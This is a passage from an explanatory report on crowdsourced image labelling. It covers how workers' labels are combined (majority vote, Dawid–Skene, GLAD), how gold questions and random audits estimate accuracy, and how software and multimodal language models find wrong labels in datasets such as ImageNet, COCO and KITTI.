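Amazon permanently closed Mechanical Turk on 30 September 2026, according to its notice. It had stopped accepting new customers two months earlier. The closure also removed Mechanical Turk workers from SageMaker Ground Truth, an Amazon service for labelling data. TechRepublic reports that Amazon gave no specific reason and named no official replacement. Requesters can turn to Prolific and other marketplaces, or to specialist companies such as Scale AI.

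Kay's survey is the clearest evidence that the marketplaces differ. Kay also paid 100 people on Prolific and 100 on Connect, another marketplace, the same $1.15 to answer the same questions. About 1% of the people on Connect and none on Prolific tended to give similar answers to contradictory statements, compared with nearly half on Mechanical Turk. Everyone was in the United States, so the comparison is weak evidence about workers elsewhere. It also measured attention during a short survey, which is less tiring than drawing hundreds of boxes.

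The 20% spam rate and the high cheating rates from Mechanical Turk are therefore probably too high for Prolific. Nobody appears to have tested this by giving the same images to workers on several marketplaces. Findings about unclear rules and missing knowledge are more likely to apply to Prolific, because those problems do not depend on dishonesty. In the wheelchair study, which used Prolific workers, a vague instruction left a quarter of the labels wrong by the requester's rules. A more honest crowd would also have trouble telling 37 kinds of sparrow apart.

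## How are several people's labels combined?

Most projects combine labels by majority vote, which works well when most workers know the answer and make their mistakes independently. Methods that also estimate each worker's reliability can do better when workers differ in skill. These methods raised the share of correct labels from about 81% to 84% on photographs of look-alike animals, but made almost no difference on easier images. No method of combining labels can reliably correct a mistake that most workers share.

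### Majority voting

Suppose five workers answer a yes-or-no question about an image, and each has a 70% chance of being right. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least three of them are right is

10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ = 0.309 + 0.360 + 0.168 = 0.837, or 83.7%.

The three terms are the probabilities that exactly three, four and five workers are right, and the coefficients 10 and 5 are the numbers of ways to choose three and four of the five workers. A majority vote among three workers is right 78.4% of the time, and a vote among eleven is right about 92% of the time.

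A second vote alone adds nothing. If two workers disagree, the requester has to pick one answer at random, and accuracy stays at 70%. The same thing happened with real labels in a test by Herde, Huseljic and colleagues (2024), in *dopanim*. Twenty student assistants identified the animals in about 10,500 photographs from iNaturalist, choosing from 15 kinds in four groups of look-alikes. The researchers used iNaturalist's Research Grade identifications as the reference and compared majority votes with different numbers of labels per image:

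| Labels per image | Majority vote correct |
|---|---|
| 1 | 67.5% |
| 2 | 67.1% |
| 3 on average | 73.7% |
| 5 | 80.7% |

### When workers share a mistake

Voting helps much less if most people mislabel the same images, as in the sparrow quiz. Suppose a quarter of the images in a yes-or-no task show a snake that laypeople mistake for another, like ImageNet's mislabelled sidewinder. If 10% of workers label each of these images correctly and 90% label each of the others correctly, the average worker is still right 70% of the time. A majority vote of five workers is now right only 74.6% of the time, because it gets nearly all the ordinary images right and nearly all the snakes wrong. Adding more workers can't raise this above 75%.

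In *The Multidimensional Wisdom of Crowds*, Welinder, Branson and colleagues (2010) showed each of 240 photographs to 40 Mechanical Turk workers and asked whether it contained a duck. The majority was right for only 68.3% of the photographs. If mistakes had been independent, 40 workers who were each right just 60% of the time would have produced a correct majority about 90% of the time. Some workers could tell ducks from other waterbirds, but others counted grebes as ducks, and a third group counted both grebes and geese as ducks.

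### Combining marks when the task is to find objects

A majority vote is often too strict when workers are searching for objects. A worker who leaves an object unmarked may not have noticed it, so a missing mark is weak evidence that nothing is there. Taking the union instead keeps every object that at least one worker marked.

Suppose an image contains 10 real objects and 20 things that people might mistake for one, such as reflections. Each of five workers has a 60% chance of marking each real object and a 5% chance of marking each false one. If their marks are independent, the average results are:

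| Objects kept | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Those marked by one worker working alone | 60% | 86% |
| Those marked by at least one of five (union) | 99% | 69% |
| Those marked by at least two of five | 91% | 95% |
| Those marked by at least three of five (majority) | 68% | Almost 100% |

The union includes nearly every object, but almost a third of its marks are false. It therefore suits projects such as COCO, where later workers could reject them. Requiring two marks is a good compromise in this example, but it would discard many objects that few workers can spot.

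A requester could combine several workers' bounding boxes by averaging them. However, Kovashka and colleagues report that having one worker draw a box and a few others check it costs less than having even two workers draw it.

### The Dawid–Skene model

A majority vote counts every worker equally. In 1979, Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a method that estimates each worker's reliability from the votes themselves, without needing any correct answers. It gives each worker j a table of probabilities:

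π_j(c, l) = the probability that worker j gives label l when the truth is c

The table can describe one-sided mistakes. If a worker calls every waterbird a duck, their "duck" votes don't help identify which waterbird is in the image. If another worker sometimes calls geese ducks but never calls ducks geese, their "goose" vote is strong evidence that the bird is a goose.

The correct labels and the tables would each be easy to estimate if the other were known. The method starts with a guess at the labels, usually the majority vote, and then alternates between estimating the tables from the labels and the labels from the tables.

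The first step estimates the tables. T_i(c) is the current probability that image i belongs to category c, and ρ(c) is how common the category is.

π_j(c, l) = (sum of T_i(c) over the images that worker j labelled l) / (sum of T_i(c) over all the images that worker j labelled)

ρ(c) = average of T_i(c) over all images

The second step uses these tables to update the label probabilities. l_ij is the label that worker j gave to image i, and ∏ means multiplying over all workers who labelled image i.

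T_i(c) = ρ(c) × ∏ π_j(c, l_ij) / (the same product, summed over all categories)

For example, suppose workers A, B and C sort 40 photographs into ducks and geese, and the majority calls 20 of them ducks and 20 geese. Their votes are as follows:

| Votes | Majority says duck | Majority says goose |
|---|---|---|
| All three agree | 11 | 11 |
| Only A disagrees | 1 | 1 |
| Only B disagrees | 4 | 4 |
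| Only C disagrees | 4 | 4 |

If we treat the majority label as correct, A is right on 19 of 20 photographs in each category, or 95%. B and C are each right on 16 of 20, or 80%. The two categories are equally common, so ρ is 0.5 for each.

Now take the photograph that A calls a duck while B and C call it a goose:

Duck: 0.5 × 0.95 × 0.20 × 0.20 = 0.019

Goose: 0.5 × 0.05 × 0.80 × 0.80 = 0.016

The probability of a duck is 0.019 / (0.019 + 0.016), or 54%, so A's vote now outweighs the other two. Updating every photograph this way and repeating the first step changes A's estimated accuracy to 96% and B's and C's to 77%. The second round raises the probability of a duck to 65%. The rounds continue until the numbers hardly change.

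The calculation uses only the votes, so it can also overturn a correct majority if A is wrong. It assumes that workers' mistakes are independent once the true category is fixed, as the survey *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024) explains. If B and C shared a false belief, their agreement would make both look more reliable.

Estimating the tables also takes a lot of data. With 15 categories, each worker's table has 210 probabilities to estimate, 14 in each of its 15 rows, because each row must add up to 1. With ImageNet's 1,000 categories it has 999,000, far more than the images one worker is likely to label.

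### Adding difficulty and bias

Dawid and Skene's model treats all images in a category as equally hard. Whitehill, Ruvolo and colleagues (2009), in *Whose Vote Should Count More*, added a difficulty for each image. In their model, GLAD, the chance that a worker gives the correct answer to a yes-or-no question is

1 / (1 + e^(−αβ))

where α is the worker's skill and β is how easy the image is. A worker with a skill of 2 has an 88% chance of being right on an image with an ease of 1, but only a 62% chance on one with an ease of 0.25. For a worker with a skill of 0.5, the chances are 62% and 53%. A skill of zero means guessing, and a negative skill means that the worker tends to give the opposite of the right answer, perhaps after misreading the instructions. GLAD then counts that worker's "yes" as evidence for "no".

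Whitehill and colleagues tested GLAD on 160 photographs of smiles. Twenty Mechanical Turk workers judged whether each smile showed real enjoyment, which involves a muscle around the eyes. Two certified experts provided the reference labels. GLAD matched the experts on 125 photographs, and the majority vote matched them on 115. The experts saw enjoyment in 58 photographs, so answering "no" every time would have matched them on 102.

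GLAD has no separate measure of bias, meaning a tendency to say "yes" or "no" too readily. Welinder and colleagues combined skill, bias and difficulty in one model. In its simplest form, each image has a position x on a scale, with clear negatives near −1 and clear positives near +1. A worker perceives that position with some random error and says "yes" if it seems to be above a personal threshold. The chance of a "yes" is

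Φ((x − τ) / σ)

where τ is the threshold, σ is the size of the worker's random error, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which rises from 0 to 1. Skilled workers have a small σ, and cautious workers have a high τ. For an image at 0.5, a worker with a σ of 0.5 and a threshold of 0 says "yes" 84% of the time. With a threshold of 1, an equally perceptive worker says "yes" only 16% of the time.

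The full model places images on several scales, so it can represent one worker as good at telling ducks from geese and another as good at telling ducks from grebes. On the duck photographs, it was right 75.4% of the time, compared with 68.3% for the majority vote and 60.4% for GLAD. GLAD may have done worse than the majority vote because the workers who shared the common mistake agreed with one another and so seemed skilled.

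### Which method works best on real image labels?

*Learning from Crowds with Unsupervised Item Response Models* (Wullschleger, Zarharan and colleagues, 2026) compared these methods on three image datasets, along with a newer model that combines image difficulty with each worker's typical confusions. CIFAR-10N, like CIFAR-10H, contains crowd labels for CIFAR-10's images. The table gives F1 scores as percentages.

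| Method | dopanim (5 labels per image) | CIFAR-10H (51) | CIFAR-10N (3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 81.15 | 99.25 | 91.16 |
| Dawid–Skene | 84.29 | 99.29 | 90.79 |
| GLAD | 82.36 | 99.24 | 91.17 |
| Newer combined model | 84.58 | 99.25 | 91.50 |

The more complex methods helped most on dopanim. Its annotators varied widely in accuracy, and Herde and colleagues found that they mostly confused animals within the same look-alike group, a pattern that Dawid–Skene's tables can record but GLAD cannot. Each annotator also labelled about 2,600 images on average, enough to fill in much of a table. CIFAR-10N's workers labelled about 200 each, which may be why Dawid–Skene did slightly worse than the majority vote there. On CIFAR-10H, 51 votes per image were already enough to settle nearly every label.

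The benefit also depends on the number of bad workers. When Wullschleger and colleagues replaced some dopanim annotators' labels with random ones, the models' advantage over the majority vote grew with the number of annotators affected. Dawid–Skene did better than the newer models when few annotators gave random labels, and worse when many did.

Majority voting can also work better than more complex methods. *The Urban Vision Hackathon Dataset and Models* (2025) describes a crowd-labelled collection of Indian traffic images. Vision models trained on its majority-vote labels did better than those trained on labels from STAPLE, which, like Dawid–Skene, estimates each annotator's reliability. The annotators had started from existing labels and changed the category of only about 7% of objects, so many of them may have accepted the same mistakes. Ahuja and colleagues reviewed earlier work and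 found that complex methods were only modestly better than majority voting.

### Estimating accuracy with gold questions

Gold questions give more direct evidence about a worker than agreement with other workers does, but a short test leaves a lot of uncertainty. The table shows 95% confidence intervals for a worker who gets 80% of the gold questions right, and how often a test with an 80% pass mark would admit a weak worker or reject a good one.

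| | 10 questions | 50 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Likely true accuracy after scoring 80% | 49% to 94% | 67% to 89% |
| Chance that a worker with 70% accuracy passes | 38% | 8% |
| Chance that a worker with 90% accuracy fails | 7% | 1% |

Halving the uncertainty takes about four times as many questions. These figures also assume that the gold questions are as hard as the rest of the job. If they are all easy, a worker can pass without being able to label the difficult images.

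Gold questions can also determine how much each vote should count. *Fine-tuning Vision Classifiers On A Budget* (2024) estimates labellers' accuracy from a small set of expert labels, then calculates the most probable label for each remaining image. For a yes-or-no question with equally likely answers, the best weight for a worker with accuracy p is log(p / (1 − p)). This gives 2.20 for a worker with 90% accuracy and 0.85 for one with 70%, so one 90% worker outvotes two 70% workers but not three.

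However, if a worker scores 80% on 10 gold questions, the right weight for that worker could be from about zero to 2.8. With 50 questions, the range is 0.7 to 2.1. One remedy is to combine gold questions with evidence from the votes. GLAD can do this by treating the answers to the gold questions as known while it estimates everything else.

Other checks can help identify good annotators. In the dopanim project, annotators who answered more questions about wildlife correctly also labelled more accurately. So did those who gave the same label when they saw an image again.

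### Asking only as many people as necessary

Giving every image the same number of votes wastes money on easy images. With adaptive collection, a project stops collecting votes on an image once its label is probable enough. ImageNet and Snapshot Serengeti both used such rules.

Suppose workers are right 80% of the time on a yes-or-no question and "yes" and "no" are equally likely. One vote makes an answer 80% probable, and a lead of two votes makes it 94% probable. A requester who stops at a lead of two needs 2.9 votes per image on average. Always collecting five votes and taking the majority gives almost exactly the same accuracy, so adaptive collection saves about 40% of the votes.

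The method in *Online crowdsourcing* (Welinder and Perona, 2010) estimates workers' abilities as labels arrive, sends more work to the best workers and excludes unreliable ones. In tests with more than 50,000 labels, it greatly reduced the number of labels needed while keeping error rates low.

*Lean Multiclass Crowdsourcing* (Van Horn, Branson and colleagues, 2018) combines adaptive collection with computer vision. A vision model's prediction can provide a starting probability. If the model gives "duck" a 90% chance and a worker with 80% accuracy agrees, the probability rises to 97%. This assumes that the model's probabilities are accurate and that it doesn't make the same mistakes as the workers. The method also accounts for the dependence between votes when workers can see earlier labels.

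Some images may never reach the required probability. According to Ahuja and colleagues, distinctive animals such as giraffes may need only two or three votes. But in one project that they cite, confidence in some empty images never rose above 97.5%, however many people looked. A requester therefore needs to set a maximum number of votes per image, after which an expert can decide or the image can keep more than one label.

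Adaptive collection can also stop too soon when workers share a mistake. If 90% of workers misidentify a snake, the first two will both be wrong 81% of the time. The rule then accepts the wrong label as 94% certain, and nobody looks at the image again.

### Soft labels

A majority vote gives the same label to an image that everyone calls a cat and one that 51% call a cat and 49% call a dog. A soft label preserves this difference and records which other categories people considered plausible. But it does not show whether people disagreed because of careless mistakes, missing knowledge or an ambiguous image.

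A soft label can mean either the share of people who would choose each category or the probability that each category is correct. If 7 of 10 workers choose "duck" over "goose", 70% is a reasonable estimate of the share. But if each worker is independently right 80% of the time and both birds are equally common, the probability that the bird is a duck is 99.6%.

*On the Calibration of Crowdsourcing Aggregators* (Singer, Arab and colleagues, 2026) compared the probabilities from several methods with how often their labels were right, using 39 crowd-labelled datasets of images and text. Vote shares were generally too low as probabilities of being correct, while the probabilities from Dawid–Skene and GLAD were too high. The average gap between probability and accuracy was 12 percentage points for vote shares and about 14 for the other two. Adjusting the probabilities using items with known answers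 cut the gap to about 6 points for Dawid–Skene but only to about 11 for vote shares.

The number of annotators needed depends on how precise the soft label has to be. The table shows this relationship for an image that 70% of people would call a cat and 30% a dog.

| Annotators | Chance that they all agree | Typical error in the vote share |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 37% | 26 percentage points |
| 5 | 17% | 20 |
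| 10 | 3% | 14 |
| 50 | Almost zero | 6 |

A disputed image will often look clear when only three people label it. Ten annotators are usually enough to reveal the disagreement, but estimating an answer's share of the vote to within 10 percentage points 95% of the time takes about 80. Small groups also miss rare answers, and using vote shares as probabilities gives zero to any category that nobody chose. *Machine Understanding of Scientific Language* (2025) describes an alternative, the softmax function, which gives every category some probability but can overcorrect when there are few votes. If three people all choose "cat" from ten categories, softmax gives "cat" a probability of only 69%.

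A single annotator can provide a soft label by saying how sure they are. Dopanim's annotators used sliders to show how likely they thought each animal was. Higher confidence generally meant higher accuracy, though annotators who were very sure were right less often than they thought. Weighting votes by this confidence improved the resulting vision model in six of seven tests, and helped most when the labels were poor.

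Wullschleger and colleagues also trained vision models on majority labels and on vote shares. They scored the models' answers by F1 and their probabilities by the Brier score, which is lower when the probabilities are closer to the truth.

| Dataset | Labels per image | F1: majority labels → vote shares | Brier score: majority labels → vote shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10H | 51 | 88.5 → 90.9 | 0.170 → 0.136 |
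| CIFAR-10N | 3 | 91.4 → 92.1 | 0.132 → 0.156 |
| dopanim | 5 | 79.8 → 79.0 | 0.276 → 0.316 |

Vote shares improved both scores only on CIFAR-10H, which has by far the most labels per image. This fits the arithmetic, but the datasets also differ in size and difficulty. A fairer test would be to train the same model on CIFAR-10H's images using 3, 10 and 50 votes per image.

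## How are wrong labels found in a finished dataset?

People find wrong labels either by checking a random sample or by having software pick out suspicious labels for review. Only the random sample gives a trustworthy estimate of the overall error rate. Using software finds more errors per hour of checking, but it flags many correct labels and misses many wrong ones. In a test on four detection datasets, the best method found 44% to 62% of the real errors, and 28% to 57% of its suggestions were actual errors. Software can also miss mistakes that occur throughout a dataset, because a model trained on the labels learns to repeat them.

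### Random audits

In a random audit, the requester draws labels at random and has a careful person check each one. Suppose the auditor checks 500 labels and finds 25 errors. The estimated error rate is 25/500 = 5%, but another random sample would have given a slightly different figure. A confidence interval shows how far off the estimate could plausibly be. The Wilson interval, published in 1927, works well for error rates:

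(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the share of errors in the sample, n is the number of labels checked, and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. With p = 0.05 and n = 500, the interval runs from 3.4% to 7.3%. If the auditor checks 500 labels and finds no errors, the formula gives an upper limit of 0.8%. The simplest textbook formula would wrongly put the error rate at zero.

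As with gold questions, halving the uncertainty takes about four times as many checks, so finding 100 errors in 2,000 labels narrows the estimated error rate to between 4.1% and 6.0%. The size of the dataset hardly matters if it is much larger than the sample, so 500 checks measure the error rate in 5 million labels about as precisely as in 50,000.

The interval accounts only for chance in which images were sampled and assumes that the auditor is always right. Guo tested one annotator on images with known answers. The annotator flagged none of the correct labels but missed 4 of the 14 wrong ones. An auditor who missed errors at the same rate would find 25 out of about 35, so the best estimate of the error rate would be 7% instead of 5%.

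Auditors also can't keep checking until the interval looks good, because the formula assumes a sample size fixed in advance. Lin, Krever and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Mislabels Are Equal*, developed an audit whose intervals stay valid no matter when the auditor stops. They compared it with other methods on 33,403 wildlife labels from Kenya, counting how many expert checks each method needed to estimate the error rate to within 2 percentage points at 95.5% confidence.

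| Method | Expert checks | Can stop at any time |
|---|---|---|
| Standard approximation | 1,481 | No |
| Serfling's bound, which avoids the approximation | 4,154 | No |
| Earlier flexible method | 4,021 | Yes |
| New method | 603 | Yes |

The new method groups the labels by species and camera and predicts each group's error rate from the checks done so far. It sends more checks to large groups and to groups where it expects the most even mix of right and wrong labels. A group with a predicted error rate of 50% can get about five times as many checks as an equally large group with a rate of 1%. The method then weights each check to correct for the uneven sampling, so a bad prediction means more checks are needed but does not bias the estimate. The saving depends on the data, and on ReImageNet's corrections the new method needed more checks than the standard approximation.

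A single error rate can also hide which errors matter. In the Kenyan project, landowners' payments depend on a biodiversity score. Labelling cattle as lions adds a rare species and raises the score, while confusing two common, related species changes it little. Correcting the submitted labels lowered the score from 8.16 to 4.94.

### What auditors overlook

Auditors usually see the existing label, and people who are unsure tend to accept it. While re-annotating four detection datasets, Penquitt and colleagues measured this tendency by collecting votes on some objects both with and without a suggested category. The suggestion raised that category's share of the vote by 17 percentage points for COCO's kitchen items and by 7 points for Pascal VOC, but made almost no difference on KITTI. The bias seems strongest where categories are easy to confuse, such as cups and bowls.

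Requesters can avoid this bias by asking auditors for their own label first, then comparing it with the existing one. This is slow with 1,000 categories. Northcutt and colleagues instead showed workers the existing label and one alternative in random order, so workers couldn't tell from the order which label was the existing one.

Finding missing objects requires a fresh search of the whole image, because checking the existing labels can't reveal them. One search may not be enough. In *From Label Error Detection to Correction* (Penquitt, Klees and colleagues, 2025), annotators searched KITTI images for people in two ways. Three annotators per image drew boxes directly, producing 2,833. Three others marked points first and then drew boxes around them, producing 2,099. The combined list had 3,078 boxes, so neither search was complete.

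The Wilson interval is usually too narrow for missing objects, because they cluster in crowded images. In their later study, Penquitt and colleagues put Pascal VOC's miss rate at 18.6%, plus or minus 1.7 points. The formula gives that margin for 2,072 independent objects, but these objects came from only 600 images, so the real uncertainty is probably larger.

### Confident learning

If 5% of labels are wrong, a random audit takes about 20 checks to find each error. Software can shorten the search by ranking the labels from most to least suspicious. Confident learning, which Northcutt and colleagues used to check ten datasets, does this by comparing the labels with a model's predictions.

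Suppose a dataset contains 300 photographs, each labelled "duck", "goose" or "grebe". The method first splits them into several parts, trains a model on all but one part, and has it predict the categories of the photographs in the part left out. It repeats this until every photograph has a prediction from a model that was not trained on it, because a model can memorise the labels it was trained on.

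The method then sets a threshold for each category. The threshold for "duck" is the average probability of "duck" among photographs labelled "duck", and the others work the same way. A category that the model finds difficult therefore gets a lower threshold. Here are the thresholds and the predictions for two photographs labelled "goose":

| | Duck | Goose | Grebe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
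| Photograph A | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.55 |
| Photograph B | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.05 |

Photograph A passes the threshold for "grebe", so the method counts it as a likely grebe with the label "goose". Photograph B passes none of the thresholds and is left out of the count. If a photograph passes several, its most probable category counts. The results for the whole dataset form a table of given against likely labels:

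| Given label | Likely duck | Likely goose | Likely grebe | All photographs with this label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duck | 57 | 2 | 1 | 120 |
| Goose | 4 | 40 | 6 | 100 |
| Grebe | 1 | 1 | 18 | 80 |

Only 60 of the 120 photographs labelled "duck" passed a threshold, so the method doubles that row to represent all 120. It also doubles the "goose" row and multiplies the "grebe" row by four. The cells where the two labels differ then add up to 34, which gives an estimated error rate of 11%.

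Finally, the method calculates a margin for every photograph, which is the probability of the given label minus the highest probability of any other label. It flags the 34 photographs with the lowest margins. Photograph A has a margin of −0.20 and photograph B has a margin of −0.45, so B is more suspicious, even though it passed no threshold.

Many of the labels that confident learning flags are correct. Northcutt and colleagues had crowd workers check the flagged labels in six image datasets:

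| Dataset | Flagged labels checked | Errors confirmed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100 | 15 | 15% |
| CIFAR-10 | 275 | 54 | 20% |
| CIFAR-100 | 2,235 | 585 | 26% |
| Caltech-256 | 2,360 | 458 | 19% |
| ImageNet | 5,440 | 2,916 | 54% |
| QuickDraw | 2,500 | 1,870 | 75% |

The share averages 35% for these six datasets and 51% for all ten, which include text and sound. Some false alarms are unusual views, such as a close-up of part of a sewing machine or a runway seen from inside a cockpit.

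The method's estimate of the error rate is also unreliable. For ImageNet it was 10.9%, close to the 11.1% that Guo later calculated from ReImageNet's labels, but for CIFAR-10 it was 2.75%, more than three times the rate based on CIFAR-10H's votes.

Experts checked both flagged and unflagged ImageNet images, which gives a rough idea of how many errors the method missed. They rejected the original label for 28% of the flagged images and 7% of the others. But nearly nine in ten images were unflagged, so the flagged images included only about a third of all the wrong labels.

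### Watching a model learn

A model tends to learn the patterns that most labels support before it memorises the exceptions. Some methods use this tendency to find wrong labels by recording how the model's predictions change during training. One is the area under the margin, which Pleiss and colleagues introduced in 2020. After each pass through the training data, the method takes the model's score for the given label and subtracts the highest score for any other category. It then averages these margins over all passes.

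Suppose the margins after four passes are −3, −2, 0 and 1 for a grebe labelled "goose", and 1, 3, 4 and 4 for a real goose. After the fourth pass, the model predicts "goose" for both images, but their average margins are −1 and 3. To choose a cut-off, the method assigns some images to a made-up extra category and measures the margins of these labels, which are certain to be wrong.

Like confident learning, this method can mistake a difficult image for a mislabelled one, because a model may also learn an unusual but correctly labelled goose late in training.

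### Finding errors in boxes

For detection datasets, software usually runs an object detector on the images and looks for predicted boxes that match no existing label. Most of these predictions are wrong, so the software has to rank them. Penquitt and colleagues compared four ways of ranking them, using the real label errors found in their re-annotation.

The simplest method ranks the unmatched boxes by the detector's confidence. Loss inspection ranks boxes by the detector's loss, a measure of how far its predictions are from the existing labels. ObjectLab scores the quality of each image's labels from 0 to 1. In this test, the researchers multiplied the detector's confidence by one minus that score, so a box with 0.8 confidence got a ranking score of 0.56 in a badly labelled image (quality 0.3) but 0.08 in a well-labelled one (quality 0.9). MetaDetect trains a second model to estimate whether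 each prediction is correct, then flags the unmatched boxes that this model rates as likely to be correct.

The table gives precision and recall for each method, along with the result of checking every unmatched box. Precision comes first in each cell.

| Method | COCO | KITTI | Pascal VOC | Cityscapes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every unmatched box | 2% / 98% | 2% / 100% | 0.4% / 100% | 2% / 100% |
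| Detector confidence | 38% / 51% | 57% / 62% | 37% / 54% | 28% / 44% |
| Loss inspection | 14% / 31% | 21% / 25% | 7% / 14% | 19% / 41% |
| ObjectLab | 35% / 28% | 41% / 34% | 29% / 23% | 24% / 39% |
| MetaDetect | 30% / 33% | 51% / 16% | 43% / 31% | 24% / 34% |

Ranking by confidence gave the best balance of precision and recall on all four datasets. A reviewer using it would check two to four suggestions for each real error found. In practice the results would probably be somewhat worse, because the researchers chose each method's cut-off using the known errors.

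Many of these errors involve small or doubtful objects. When Penquitt and colleagues counted only large, clear errors, MetaDetect did best on three of the four datasets. Its lead was large only on KITTI, where it had 36% precision and 48% recall, compared with 20% and 49% for detector confidence.

The choice of detector can matter more than the ranking method. Most of the results in the table come from the detector Grounding DINO, but loss inspection needed a different one, Cascade R-CNN. On Pascal VOC, where Cascade R-CNN was much the weaker detector, ranking its boxes by confidence gave only 6% precision and 19% recall, and none of the other methods did much better with it. Penquitt and colleagues report that even the best methods in the earlier study of KITTI's pedestrians missed up to 66% of the errors.

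### Planted errors are easier to find

Researchers often test these methods by adding errors to a dataset, because they then know where every error is. *Learning to Detect Label Errors by Making Them* (Penquitt, Riedlinger and colleagues, 2025) also uses planted errors for training. The researchers altered about a fifth of the labelled objects in several datasets by deleting the object, giving it a random wrong category or adding an invented object beside it. They then trained a model to find the changes by comparing the labels with another model's predictions.

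The results for Cityscapes, a segmentation dataset in this test, were much worse on real errors:

| Type of error | Known errors | Found | False alarms | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted | 3,106 | 2,975 | 4,423 | 40% | 96% |
| Real | 459 | 323 | 4,568 | 7% | 70% |

Precision fell mainly because there were fewer errors to find, as the number of false alarms hardly changed. The lower recall suggests that real errors are also harder to recognise than planted ones, perhaps because annotators confuse similar things, while the planted errors used random categories.

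The true recall is probably below 70%. The researchers compiled the list of real errors by reviewing suggestions from their own method and one older method, so the list leaves out any errors that both missed. But some of the false alarms may be real errors that nobody has confirmed.

Planted errors also exaggerated the new method's lead in recall, which was 63 percentage points on planted errors and about 11 on real ones. The older method found only 33% of the planted errors, partly because it cannot detect invented objects, but it found 60% of the real ones.

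### Checks by multimodal language models

A multimodal language model can review suspicious labels before a person sees them. In *AutoVDC*, Vasa, Ramadwar and colleagues (2025) compared the labels in driving datasets with the output of an object detector. Where the two differed, they showed a language model the disputed box on a crop of the image and asked whether the box contained the named object and fitted it well. The table gives the share of planted errors in KITTI that each language model recognised at this second stage, and the precision of the whole system.

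| Model | Badly placed boxes | Wrong categories | Missing labels | Invented objects | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 59% | 95% | 80% | 100% | 84% |
| Gemini Flash 2.0 | 65% | 96% | 74% | 99% | 83% |
| DeepSeek-VL2 | 1% | 57% | 99% | 80% | 99% |
| Llama 3.2 | 14% | 38% | 89% | 52% | 89% |
| Llama 3.2 with extra training | 90% | 97% | 95% | 100% | 94% |

GPT-4.1 and Gemini were good at recognising wrong categories but often accepted badly placed boxes. Extra training on similar planted errors largely fixed this weakness in Llama. These are all old models, and newer ones may judge boxes better.

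Precision would be lower on most real datasets, because they have a smaller share of wrong labels than the test, where about 30% were wrong. If only 3% were wrong and GPT-4.1 made mistakes at the same rates, its precision would be about 27%. The system also found 39 previously unknown errors in KITTI's original labels.

Guo tested two newer models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, on real errors in ImageNet's category labels, and flagged a label only if both models rejected it. Measured against ReImageNet, the flags had 68% precision and 47% recall on randomly chosen images. On images that Guo had selected because other models got them wrong, precision was 86% and recall was 68%. About half of the labels on the selected images were wrong, compared with 11% on the random images, which partly explains the higher precision.

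A simpler check uses CLIP, a model that measures how well text matches an image. *Sanitizing Manufacturing Dataset Labels Using Vision-Language Models* (Mahjourian and Nguyen, 2025) applies it to manufacturing images with labels from people and web pages. A low score can reveal a misspelt or irrelevant label. CLIP can also search the dataset's other labels for a better match.

### Images that every model gets wrong

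When many models disagree with an image's label, the label is often wrong. Guo took 66 classifiers trained on ImageNet's labels and ran them on its 50,000 validation images. All 66 disagreed with the label on 1,892 images. ReImageNet's annotators had reached a decision on 1,833 of these. Of those 1,833, 61% had a wrong label, compared with 11.1% of all images, and another 26% had a correct label but showed several labelled objects.

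Checking only the images that every classifier gets wrong has fairly high precision but low recall, since these images include only about a fifth of ImageNet's wrong labels. Using a single classifier, ResNet-50, gives lower precision but higher recall. The quarter of images it gets wrong include more than 60% of all the wrong labels, but only 28% of these images are mislabelled. Requiring every classifier to fail is hardly better than averaging their confidence in the label. When Guo selected the same share of images by lowest average confidence, 58% had wrong labels.

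When every model gets an image wrong, the image may be hard or its label may be wrong. Researchers who build difficult test sets by keeping the images that models get wrong therefore also collect label errors. In Guo's tests on ImageNet, each halving of the number of images kept multiplied the share of wrong labels by about 1.4.

ImageNet-Hard, for example, consists of images that CLIP misclassified in all 324 crops tested. About half of them come from ImageNet. Guo matched 5,464 of those ImageNet images to decided ReImageNet annotations and found that 32% had no correct label among the answers the test accepts, so the test marks a model right on them only when it gives a wrong label.

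Selecting images that a model misclassifies does not always leave this many wrong labels. To build ImageNet-A, people chose clear pictures of a single object from photographs that ResNet-50 had misclassified. The annotator in Guo's study found wrong labels in 10% of the images they could decide on, which is no higher than in ImageNet itself. The human check may have removed many of the errors. The two language models recognised only one of the 14 wrong labels that the annotator found, so they were a poor substitute for a human check here.

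### Mistakes that models learn

Software is least likely to find a mistake that occurs throughout the training data. Nearly all the ImageNet validation images labelled "black-footed ferret" show pet ferrets. ImageNet's makers collected the training images in the same way, so those probably contain the same mistake. A model trained on them would learn to label pet ferrets as black-footed ferrets, so its predictions would match the wrong labels, and the software might flag the few correct ones instead. Using separate images for training and prediction, as confident learning does, would not help because both sets would contain the mistake.

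Northcutt and colleagues tested classifiers on 1,428 ImageNet images whose labels crowd workers had corrected. NASNet-large, a large classifier, predicted the original wrong label for 20% of them, compared with 7% for the much smaller ResNet-18. The comparison may favour ResNet-18, because the closely related ResNet-50 helped choose the images and suggest the corrections.

In another example, KITTI's annotators left many distant objects unlabelled. Penquitt and colleagues trained Cascade R-CNN on these labels, and it matched them much better than Grounding DINO, which had no such training (average precision of 54 against 25). But Cascade R-CNN was much worse at finding label errors. Ranking its boxes by confidence gave 28% precision and 30% recall, compared with 57% and 62% for Grounding DINO. It had probably learned to ignore many of the objects that the annotators left unlabelled.

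A model trained on other data is less likely to share a dataset's particular mistakes, though it may have learned the same confusion from that data. A random audit avoids this problem only if the auditor knows the subject, because most laypeople would also accept a wrong label on a pet ferret.

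## How are wrong labels corrected, and can AI models do it?

People correct labels by editing them one at a time, by voting on them again, or by sending disputes to an expert. Any of these methods can add more errors than it removes if done carelessly. AI models already help by suggesting and checking labels. In one case study, when a model disagreed with trained annotators on hard images, the annotators adopted its answer about half the time. But people accept suggestions too readily, and a test whose labels come from a model favours that model.

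### Three ways to repair a label

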